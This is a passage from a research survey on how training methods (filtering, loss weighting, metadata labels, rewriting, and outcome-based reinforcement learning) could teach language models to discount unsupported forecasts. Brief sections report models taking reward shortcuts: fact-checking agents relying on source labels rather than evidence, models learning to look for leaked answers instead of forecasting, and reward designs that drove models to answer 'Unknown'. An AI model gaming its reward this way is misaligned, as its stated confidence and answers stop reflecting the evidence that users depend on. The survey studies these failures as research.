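Filters can also remove some people's writing more than others'. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters on web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. The size of this bias is uncertain, because another classifier had sorted the texts by dialect. When native speakers checked texts from a different web corpus that this classifier had labelled as African American Language with similar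 confidence, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a good filter should remove. But most bare predictions are probably in informal writing, so a filter aimed at them would very likely remove a lot of it.

A filter may also pick up an irrelevant feature of its examples. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier meant to recognise high-quality text had learned to favour short texts because its good examples were short. The bias disappeared only when the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad examples. A classifier trained to tell reasoned predictions from bare ones could easily make the opposite mistake, keeping long-winded predictions and dropping brief ones, because reasons add length.

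### Weighting the loss

Instead of deleting a document, developers can multiply its loss by a weight. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) uses a loss of this form, where wᵢ is the weight of document xᵢ:

L = w₁L(x₁) + w₂L(x₂) + … + w_N L(x_N)

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) treats data selection as an extreme case of weighting, because a weight of 0 deletes a document and a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged.

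Suppose 90 bare documents say that yes, the bank will fail, and ten careful ones say no. Without weights, training pushes the model's probability of "yes" towards the share of documents that say it, which is 90%. If each bare document has a weight w and each careful one a weight of 1, the model's probability moves instead towards

90w / (90w + 10)

| Weight on each bare document | Probability of "yes" |
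|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.03 | 21% |
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0 | 0% |

With a weight of 0.1, the 90 bare documents count as nine out of a weighted total of 19, or about 47%. The weight multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.1, from 9 to 1 down to 0.9 to 1.

The result is still a share of documents, not the probability that the bank will fail, although the calculation looks like an update by Bayes' rule. If 20% of banks in this position fail, the correct weight is about 0.028, which nobody could work out without knowing how often such banks fail. A weight of 0 doesn't leave the model with the careful writers' real opinion either. They may each have thought that the bank had a 30% chance of failing and written that it would survive, which would teach the model that failure is impossible.

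The weights may also have less effect than the formula implies. Developers commonly train language models with AdamW, an algorithm that adjusts the size of each training step according to how large recent gradients have been. *From Reliable Text to Real Voices* (2026), a speech synthesis paper, gives less reliable recordings a smaller weight, down to a minimum of 0.10, and notes that this need not shrink AdamW's steps in proportion. If some of a model's parameters respond mainly to unsupported predictions, AdamW will partly cancel the effect of giving those predictions less weight.

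Developers already weight training data, but they do it to make models learn faster. *DataFlex* (2026) describes one method that gives more weight to texts with a high loss, and another that favours texts similar to a chosen set. The method in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) instead gives less weight to whole subject areas with a high loss, so that an area with four times the loss gets half the weight. *DomainPilot* (2026) warns that a text's loss can be high because the text is new to the model, noisy, difficult or merely short.

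Loss would be a particularly bad guide for weighting forecasts. Giving more weight to high-loss text would tend to favour bare predictions over reasoned ones, because bare predictions probably have a higher loss. Giving more weight to low-loss text would favour widely repeated predictions, because the model has already learned to expect them.

### Where the weights could come from

The most direct way to set the weights would be to use each author's track record. Developers would have to know who wrote what, and data processing usually discards this information. Keeping it need not take much extra storage or processing time. *OriginBlame* (2026) introduces a system that links every token to its author, and reports a test on 220,000 Chinese Wikipedia pages with 483,000 authors. Storage grew by 23%, and one common processing tool ran 4% slower. But Wikipedia records who made every edit, whereas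 much of the web is anonymous. Even when the author is known, the record may be too short to show much, as it was for most of the American pundits.

Rating whole outlets is easier, but a newspaper may be reliable about yesterday's vote and poor at predicting next year's. Guan points out that a source's reliability depends on the claim, which a single rating per source misses. Developers could have a language model produce the ratings, but the model ratings that Ashkinaze and colleagues collected agreed only moderately with published ones. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true answers from false ones, but no better at adjusting to the source's reliability.

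Weights could depend instead on whether a document presents evidence. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter model to score the reliability of web texts from 0.1 to 1. One criterion in its prompt is whether transparent methods, such as statistical data, support a statement. On statements from outlets it hadn't seen in training, its scores were off by 0.09 on average.

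But the scores it learned from had little to do with evidence. Chandra and colleagues started with each outlet's average rating from three media-rating organisations. To create examples of unreliable text, they damaged some articles and multiplied the rating by the share of information that language models judged to have survived. The example below shows how this changes the score of an article from an outlet rated 0.9.

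| Change to the article | Share of information kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.90 |
| Common words misspelled | 85% | 0.77 |
| Words cut down to their stems | 62% | 0.56 |
| Numbers falsified or deleted | 50% | 0.45 |
| Words swapped for their opposites | 40% | 0.36 |

An undamaged article that predicts a bank failure without giving any reason would also score 0.90. A detailed argument from an outlet rated 0.5 would score 0.5, however good its evidence. Misspelling "the" lowers the score, so the model has learned to penalise careless typing. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that fixed ratings do not reflect differences between an outlet's articles. One of the three organisations is Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings Liao and Cao call contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

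A better scorer could look for evidence directly, but it would still overrate some predictions and underrate others. Forecasters can cite invented studies, and people committed to one big idea usually have plenty of arguments for it. A page that gives only a prediction market's price would get the lowest weight because it contains no evidence, even though it may be the best forecast in the corpus. The scorer would therefore have to consider track record as well as evidence, so that a source with a good enough record wouldn't need to give evidence for its predictions.

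Finally, the weights could reflect how independent the documents are. The formula in the previous section for the error of an average implies that n forecasts whose errors have a correlation ρ are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 90 bare documents are worth about nine, which justifies the weight of 0.1 without assuming that their authors are worse forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about two. The careful writers may have read the same reports as one another, though. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.1, the ten of them are worth about five, and the probability of "yes" goes back up to 63%.

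Developers would have to estimate the correlation from past outcomes or from signs of copying. Text matching finds reprints but misses a columnist who rewords someone else's forecast. It also penalises a reprint whose editor checked the story first. Rewarding agreement would be the worst choice. *CrEst* (2025) scores the documents that a search tool retrieves by how similar each one is to the others, assuming that most of them are reliable. In the bank example, this method would give the 90 documents the highest scores, and copies of one post would score especially well.

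### Putting the source in front of the text

Labelling leaves the documents unchanged and gives the model information it can use to tell them apart. *Metadata conditioning* places information about a document, such as its web address, before its text during pretraining.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document began with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, the documents had no labels, so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion, using 33% less data. With the same amount of data, the MeCo model averaged 56.7 on ten tests and the ordinary model 55.7, but the researchers ran each experiment only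 once.

The labels still helped when Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes. They concluded that labels mainly serve to group documents from the same source. A consistent pseudonym would therefore be enough to label an anonymous forecaster's predictions.

Users can also put a web address in the prompt. The MeCo model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense with the address of a trivia site in the prompt, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved its answers. A website that doesn't exist has no track record, so the model must have been responding to the kind of text that such a name suggests rather than to the source's reliability.

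Later experiments gave conflicting results about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025) found that with web addresses added, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion, but that topic labels and quality scores didn't speed up training. Even the addresses improved test results only when the prompt included five worked examples. The researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit of MeCo, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

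The quality scores had been whole numbers, and only three values appeared in the data. In November, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used scores at least ten times as fine. These reduced the training needed by as much as web addresses did, although using both together gave no further benefit. So a model can use a quality score, but this one measured educational value, and a clear explanation of why 2023 was certain to bring a recession could have scored very well.

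Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. The grammars came from five choices, each between two sets of rules, and the labels revealed none, some or all of these choices. They then gave the models the beginning of a string without a label and checked whether the models could complete it grammatically.

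| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Labels giving three choices | Labels giving all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

The models trained with detailed labels had learned to rely on them, and were worse at identifying the grammar from a few symbols. A question to a chatbot such as "Will the bank fail by June?" is also a short prompt with no label. A model that had learned to tell careful forecasters from careless ones by their web addresses might therefore be poor at choosing whose forecast to give.

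These experiments measured training speed, general performance or how well a model continues a text, but not whether a model gives less weight to weak testimony. The experiment with random tags suggests that a model could do this, but only if the labels correlate with the accuracy of claims elsewhere in the training text.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came closer by testing whether labels help a model choose between conflicting answers. They trained models on news with or without labels for the web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and named a different country in the prompt each time. The three-billion-parameter model trained without labels switched its preference correctly for 21.4% of the pairs, compared with 24.1% for the one trained with them. The improvement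 is small, and both answers to these questions are correct in some country, unlike conflicting newspaper predictions about whether a bank will fail, at least one of which must be wrong.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest publication dates as a possible next label. Dates would be especially useful for forecasts, since "The bank will fail next year" doesn't identify a year without one. But the dates in a web corpus can be misleading. *TiMoE* (2025), which trained separate parts of a model on text from different periods, had only the date on which a crawler collected each page. If a 2019 post made that forecast and a crawler collected it in 2024, the post would seem to predict a failure in 2025 instead of 2020. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) shows mathematically that the year helps a model much less when it reads documents in chronological order than when they are shuffled, presumably because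 neighbouring documents in chronological order mostly have the same year.

Labelling is at least practical at full scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large released model trained with labels before each text that gave its content type, language, subject area and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict both the labels and the text, and after that only the text. The labels did not include a date or a measure of reliability.

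### Rewriting a prediction as a report

Developers could instead have a language model rewrite "The bank will fail by June" as "On 3 March 2025, a user of an investment forum predicted, without giving a reason, that the bank would fail by June 2025." The new sentence is true whatever happens to the bank. It also teaches a model something about what people expected, which filtering would have removed. The rewriting model could also merge copies of a prediction by stating that 40 websites carried the same forecast from a news agency.

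The evidence on whether this would work is indirect and mixed. Adding "a user of an investment forum" may achieve nothing by itself, since naming credible sources made little difference in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. But rewriting also removes the direct statement of the claim, and direct statements did strengthen belief. Attributing first-person reactions to somebody else only partly reduced their effect. If the same is true of forecasts, a model that reads thousands of attributed predictions will still come to expect the event, though somewhat less.

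Rewriting only the bare predictions as reports would also distort the balance. In the bank example, only the ten careful documents would still state an outcome directly, and all ten say that the bank will survive. A model that kept reports and direct statements perfectly separate would then be sure that the bank would survive, just as if the developers had deleted the other 90 documents. To avoid this, the developers would have to rewrite the careful forecasts too, including their reasons and any probabilities.

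The rewriter can introduce errors. If a post has no date or author, it must leave them out or make them up, and it may mistake a joke for a forecast. It could also miss a reason given earlier in the discussion and wrongly add "without giving a reason". Rewriting every forecast in a web corpus would take far more computation than adding a label, since a language model has to read each passage and write a new one. Rewriting still seems the most promising of the four changes, because it keeps the most information and doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which forecasters are good.

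### Training on labelled falsehoods

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping false claims in the training data and teaching the model to reject them. False claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction, would make up 5–10% of the fine-tuning text. This trains the model to give the correction, whereas putting a warning above a false document still trains it to continue the falsehood, and did little against plausible claims.

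They tested this on four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had debunked. They mixed these with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers. On average, the models rejected 76% of 200 false claims that hadn't been in the training data, up from 46%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 40% to 52.5%.

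Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. Models trained only on health claims rejected 84% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 62% of false political claims. Raising the share of false claims from 5% to 10% helped one model a little more, but at 20% its score on a general knowledge test was about three points lower.

Raza and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on the ordinary questions alone, so those questions may account for part of the gain. The rejection rate also covers only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The researchers leave the risk of excessive refusals to future work.

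The second weakness would be serious for forecasts. A model trained on failed predictions and their corrections could learn that predictions fail, and would then underrate the good ones. Developers would need to include the predictions that came true, in the right proportion. Raza and colleagues also list phrases such as "some experts believe" as typical of misinformation, but a forecaster who writes this may be describing the evidence honestly.

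Fact-checkers could correct the claims in this experiment because the truth was already known, but nobody can correct a prediction such as "The bank will fail by June" until June is over.

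## Training models on how events turned out

After June, developers know whether the bank failed and can use the answer to train a model. They ask it "Will the bank fail by June?" as if it were still spring, often including news articles published by then. The model writes out some reasoning and states a probability. A program calculates a reward by comparing the probability with the outcome, and reinforcement learning makes answers with high rewards more likely. Developers mostly use events that happened after the model's training text ends, so the text doesn't contain the outcomes.

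Many of these projects have the model answer each question several times and compare each answer's reward with the average. Suppose four attempts give the bank different probabilities of failing, and the bank survives. Each attempt's reward is 1 minus the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 0 because the bank didn't fail.

| Stated chance of failure | Reward | Reward minus the average |
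|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | +0.225 |
| 20% | 0.96 | +0.195 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.015 |
| 80% | 0.36 | −0.405 |

Training makes the reasoning behind the first two answers more likely and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. Next-token training on an article predicting the failure would have pushed the model toward predicting failure, even though the bank survived.

If the bank had failed through bad luck, the 80% forecast would have earned the higher reward. A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast, so the method uses thousands of questions to average out the luck.

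### Why an honest probability earns the most

Suppose an event has a true probability r and the model states f. The squared gap is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, so the expected Brier score is

r(1 − f)² + (1 − r)f² = r − 2rf + f² = r(1 − r) + (f − r)²

The model can't change r(1 − r), and (f − r)² is zero only when f = r. The model therefore gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Scoring rules with this property are called *strictly proper*.

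The log score is strictly proper too. The model scores ln f if the event happens and ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, so its expected score is r ln f + (1 − r) ln(1 − f). The slope of this expression, r/f − (1 − r)/(1 − f), is zero only when f = r. Next-token training uses the same rule, but applies it to the words people wrote about the event.

The Brier score and the log score differ most in how they treat extreme mistakes. If a model gives a 1% chance to an event that happens, its Brier penalty is 0.98 and its log penalty is 4.6. At 0.01%, the Brier penalty rises only to about 1, but the log penalty doubles to 9.2. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that the Brier score made training more stable, perhaps because no single miss can produce a very large penalty.

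Some natural-looking rewards are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between f and the outcome, rather than its square, its expected value would be r + f(1 − 2r). For an event with a 60% chance, the best answer would be 100%, so the reward would train the model to predict uncertain events with certainty.

The training algorithm can also distort the probabilities a model learns, even when the scoring rule is proper. One popular algorithm divides each reward by how much the rewards vary among attempts at the same question. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can change the probability that training favours. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's attempts cluster around 10%. Their rewards vary about nine times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, so dividing by the variation makes each occurrence count for a ninth as much.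 According to the paper's formula, training then pushes the model towards about 1% instead of 10%. When the researchers removed the division, Brier and log scores improved and accuracy stayed about the same.

### How a reward could teach discounting

Suppose each training question comes with one article predicting the event. The event happens 20% of the time when the article gives no reasons and 60% of the time when it gives good evidence. Here are the expected Brier scores for three ways of using the articles, where lower is better.

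| Forecast | Bare predictions | Supported predictions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for both | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 40% for both | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 20% for bare, 60% for supported | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A model gets the highest reward when it discounts unsupported predictions and relies on supported ones, so training should teach it to do this. The model reads the whole article before it states a probability, and the training data links each claim to its outcome, which web text rarely does.

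But in this example, a model gets more than two-thirds of the possible improvement just by lowering all its forecasts from 70% to 40%. A better Brier score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to tell bare predictions from supported ones. And if bare predictions came true as often as supported ones in the training questions, the model would learn to treat them alike.

Reinforcement learning also can only reward successes that occur during training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with a key that was normally reliable, the models chose the hammer 56% of the time, almost exactly the probability that the lock had changed. Reinforcement learning raised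 this to 77%, because it rewarded opening the chest and the hammer was now more likely to work. But when the original games had rarely shown anyone switching to the hammer in time, the models seldom tried it, and reinforcement learning often made them try it even less. A training run had an even chance of learning to switch when about 35 of its groups of attempts were expected to contain a successful switch.

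Probabilities are easier to learn in this respect, since an attempt with a forecast of 60% can score better than several at 70%, even if no attempt gives 20%. But checking whether an article gives any reasons is a separate step, and training can't reward the model for that step if it never takes it.

### Whether anyone has measured the shift

No published study seems to have measured whether training on outcomes makes a model trust supported predictions more and bare ones less. The closest measurement is in AlphaBet, for which Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events from Polymarket. The model searched a news archive and forecast each event from several dates. To separate better searching from better forecasting, the researchers saved the articles that the original and trained models had found, then had several models forecast from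 each set. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question they are twice the usual scores.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found by the original model | Articles found by the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, original | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
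| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06. It was already ahead by about 0.035 without any articles, so about 0.025 of the gain might come from using the articles better. Discounting bare predictions could explain some of that, but so could better use of dates or facts. The researchers didn't label the claims in the articles, so the results don't separate these explanations.

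In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) did find that training made a model rely more on how sources were labelled. They gave Qwen3-8B pieces of evidence labelled by how trustworthy their sources were, and rewarded it mainly for correct verdicts. They then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the evidence. The swap changed 10.5% of the model's confident verdicts before training and 15.0% after. The reward did not depend on the labels, but the correct verdict on every training claim with a low-trust source was that the evidence refuted it.

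Su and colleagues call this a shortcut, since the evidence hadn't changed. But outright reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, and the increase came from the model switching between a verdict and "not enough information". Some of that sensitivity to the source could be useful for a bare prediction, because the reader has little else to judge it by. The effect was small and inconsistent in a model half the size.

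Researchers can measure the shift directly. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models that a source with a stated record of accuracy put the chance of heads at a certain figure, then showed them more tosses of the coin. They used the change in the models' estimates to calculate how many tosses would carry the same weight as the source's figure. The result depended heavily on how the question was worded. With one wording, the figure carried as much weight as 54 tosses, and with another, no number of tosses would change the estimate. Researchers could run a similar test before and after outcome training, using forecasts with and without reasons.

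Developers could also reward discounting itself. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) had a language model that didn't know the outcome grade each stage of a forecaster's research. Part of the grade covers how reliable the sources are and how the forecaster treats unverified or repeated reports. Their 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.192 before this reinforcement learning and 0.184 for GPT-5.5. They didn't test the part about sources separately, so it's unclear how much discounting contributed, if at all.

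Chai and colleagues justify grading the research with a result from 150 forecasts on 30 questions, where forecasts with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as those without. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. That may be true of a single outcome, but the same result could mean that some of these errors don't matter much. A grader that marks down unexplained claims might also penalise a forecaster for relying on a prediction market's price, and nobody would discover the mistake without checking outcomes.

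### OpenForecaster

Early work trained models to imitate good forecasts. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) combined a news search with fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning, using only cases where its forecast had beaten the human crowd's. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead rewarded the forecasts directly, using 10,000 real questions and 90,000 machine-written ones. Its best system combined seven training runs, had a Brier score of 0.190, and beat much larger models.

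Prediction markets provide few questions, and most are yes-or-no questions, which a model with bad reasoning can often get right by luck. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead made questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, such as whom Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by mid-July 2025. Another model rejected unclear questions, chose the best one from each article and removed hints about the answer. This left 52,183 of about 745,000 questions.

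They used these questions, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, to train OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B with eight billion parameters. For each question, it received up to five passages from articles published at least a month before the answer was due. It gave its best answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Its reward was

- 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer was right
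- −q² if the answer was wrong

The extra 1 for a right answer doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by being honest. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p + p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q = p. Without the extra 1, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right would earn only 0.01 on average, barely more than giving up. A model trained without it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. With the extra 1, the same guess earns 0.11 on average, and such answers fell to about 4%. A model rewarded only for right answers gave such bad probabilities that it would have scored better by always giving a confidence of zero.

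Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, from five news outlets that they hadn't used in training. The model had a better Brier score than every larger model in the comparison, including GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many parameters. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but less accurate than some of the others. On 86 questions from another benchmark, FutureX, it was the most accurate by a large margin. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it beat DeepSeek-R1 but did clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

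A model can learn little from most of the training questions about whether predicted events happen at all. The question about Ukraine presupposes that parliament will confirm somebody, because it was written from a newspaper report that parliament had done so. Journalists are much less likely to write an article that could supply a question about a takeover that was never completed. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on open-ended questions, it got no better at the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, so they added the other 2,000. If any of the training taught OpenForecaster to doubt people who say that a bank will fail, it was probably that small set.

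OpenForecaster's training recipe has had mixed results elsewhere. When Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their own benchmark. The trained model also searched less than the original when it could find its own articles. The recipe supplies the articles, so it doesn't reward a model for searching for more.

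### The forecasters of 2026

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, January 2026) reported that training Qwen3-32B on how events turned out improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model then beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size.

Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, after a separate system researched each one. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's, on a Metaculus scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Without the research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only three points. The best combination of five forecasts included two from the trained model, because it was accurate and made different mistakes from the others.

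Newer systems also learn to do the research. AlphaBet improved GLM-4.5-Air's score from 0.731 to 0.626 on the scale that adds up the error on every possible answer, almost level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters that scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard, since the researchers had left out any that were nearly settled according to market prices, but the market still scored about 0.19.

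The trained model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it searched less often, 2.25 times per question instead of 3.8. Afifi and colleagues describe this as learning "evidence discipline". It is equally possible that the model learned to rely on cautious base rates and benefits less from searching.

### A cheaper correction

Developers can also correct a forecaster's probabilities without retraining it. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (May 2026), Dai, Teehan and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to take a question and another model's forecast and produce a better probability. It learned from the outcomes of 7,824 questions and from the distribution of human forecasters' estimates. The table compares it with the two fine-tuned forecasters and with isotonic regression, a standard method that rescales probabilities without changing their order. The scores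 are ordinary Brier scores on questions that resolved from August 2025 onwards.

| Forecaster | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.258 |
| OpenForecaster (trained from Qwen3-8B) | 0.157 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-8B with isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-8B with the new calibrator | 0.137 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Future-as-Label (trained from Qwen3-32B) | 0.137 | 0.258 |
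| Qwen3-32B with isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-32B with the new calibrator | 0.133 | 0.228 |

The calibrator beat both fine-tuned forecasters, and on Metaculus and Polymarket even isotonic regression matched or beat them. The calibrator and isotonic regression had an advantage there because they had learned from earlier questions on the same platforms. Kalshi, a prediction market that Dai and colleagues used only for testing, is a fairer comparison. The calibrator still did best there, but isotonic regression no longer helped, and Future-as-Label did worse than the model it started from.

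On the first set, a version of the calibrator given only the question, with no forecast to correct, scored 0.140, which is better than OpenForecaster. Much of the improvement on these questions can therefore come from learning what kinds of event usually happen. The calibrator also isn't given the articles, so it can lower a forecast that is too high for that kind of question, but it can't adjust for whether the forecaster relied on a columnist's guess or a regulator's announcement. Including the forecaster's written reasoning hardly changed the results.

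*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for a comparison of outcome training and external calibrators that uses the same data, model and computing budget for both. To address unsupported predictions, the comparison should also include articles in which researchers have marked which claims come with reasons.

### When the future leaks into the past

All of these methods depend on hiding the outcome from the model, which is difficult. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues initially selected contained the answer in their wording. Training on the questions without removing these leaks made the model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer instead of forecasting. *Curating the Future*, the paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, mentions this problem in its abstract.

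Articles can leak the outcome too. Editors update old pages without changing the date, and search engines may rank a page higher because of what happened later. Chandak and colleagues therefore used monthly snapshots of the news instead of a search engine. Afifi and colleagues allowed live searches but blocked prediction-market sites, removed text dated after the forecast, and had Claude Haiku reject any page that seemed to reveal the outcome.

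Leaks would be especially harmful when teaching a model to discount bare predictions. Suppose an editor adds "the bank will not survive June" to an April article after regulators have closed the bank. In the training data, this looks like a bare prediction that came true. A model that saw many such articles would learn to trust bare predictions more.

The model may also have memorised the outcome during pretraining. Qwen3 has no published cutoff date, and OpenForecaster's questions go back to January 2024, although the model usually treats events from that year as future events. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark that also checks the evidence behind forecasts, warns that a correct forecast can rest on memorised facts or invented sources.

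### Distant and rare events

Training a model on how events turned out requires known outcomes, which favours questions that resolve soon. Afifi and colleagues set their forecasts 7 to 90 days before the outcome, and all of AlphaBet's forecast dates fall within seven months. Forecasting each event from several dates helped AlphaBet most when the outcome was more than two weeks away, which suggests that practice on longer-range forecasts is useful. But nobody can yet reward a model for the accuracy of its forecasts about 2040.

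A discount learned from predictions about next month may also be wrong for predictions about the distant future. An analyst who predicts that a bank will fail by June will soon face readers who know whether it did, but may have retired before anyone can check a prediction that banking will end by 2040. If that makes people careless about distant predictions, a model trained on near-term ones will give distant ones too much weight.

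For long-range questions, researchers can at least check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, although consistent forecasts can all be wrong. Chandak and colleagues did this with questions about events up to 2028. The main text of their paper reports that training reduced inconsistencies by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the detailed results in its appendix give 15% and 4%. OpenForecaster even became worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%.

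Rare events are a problem because each case has only one outcome. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each time. A model that predicts 2% has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one that predicts 1%, and it would take about 1,600 independent cases to distinguish that difference from luck. A model that predicts 0% also scores only 0.0001 worse, so training on the Brier score would do little to stop a model from ruling the disaster out. The log score would give that model an infinite penalty the first time a disaster happened, but the training data might not contain one.

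Adding questions to a training set doesn't always add outcomes. AlphaBet's 3,965 training tasks came from 1,028 events, and ten questions about the same war may all depend on one ceasefire. Li, Li and Cong point out that when most outcomes go the same way, a forecaster can do well by giving the base rate every time. A model that did this would discount alarming unsupported predictions whether or not the people making them had relevant knowledge.

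### From forecasting questions to conversation

OpenForecaster's training also improved its calibration on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on two difficult exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. None of these tests is about the future, so the model seems to have learned something general about how often it is right. Chandak and colleagues suggest using the improved calibration to reduce false statements, for instance by replacing any answer given with less than 10% confidence with "I do not know".

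But all these tests ask for a short answer that a grader can mark. A customer who asks a chatbot whether to move their savings hasn't asked for a probability, and the reply might be four paragraphs long. Chandak and colleagues left long answers out of their work because it is unclear how to grade them.

One solution is linguistic calibration, the method from the first section that Band and colleagues introduced in 2024. It scores the forecasts a reader makes from the model's text instead of the model's own forecasts. If a passage says "the bank will fail", the reader makes a confident forecast, which is penalized heavily if the bank survives. If it says "a few analysts expect it to fail, but most banks in this position recover", the reader makes a more cautious forecast, and the penalty is smaller. The method could also work with questions about the future that have since been resolved.

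Without a test, it is unclear whether a model that learns to discount bare predictions in forecasting exercises will also do so in conversation. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a model trained under an instruction to play a role showed what it had learned mostly when playing that role, which gives some reason for doubt. Forecasting exercises also have a distinctive format, with a date, resolution criteria and a request for a probability. A model might put the bank's chance of failing at 20% in that format but warn a worried customer that the bank is expected to fail by June.
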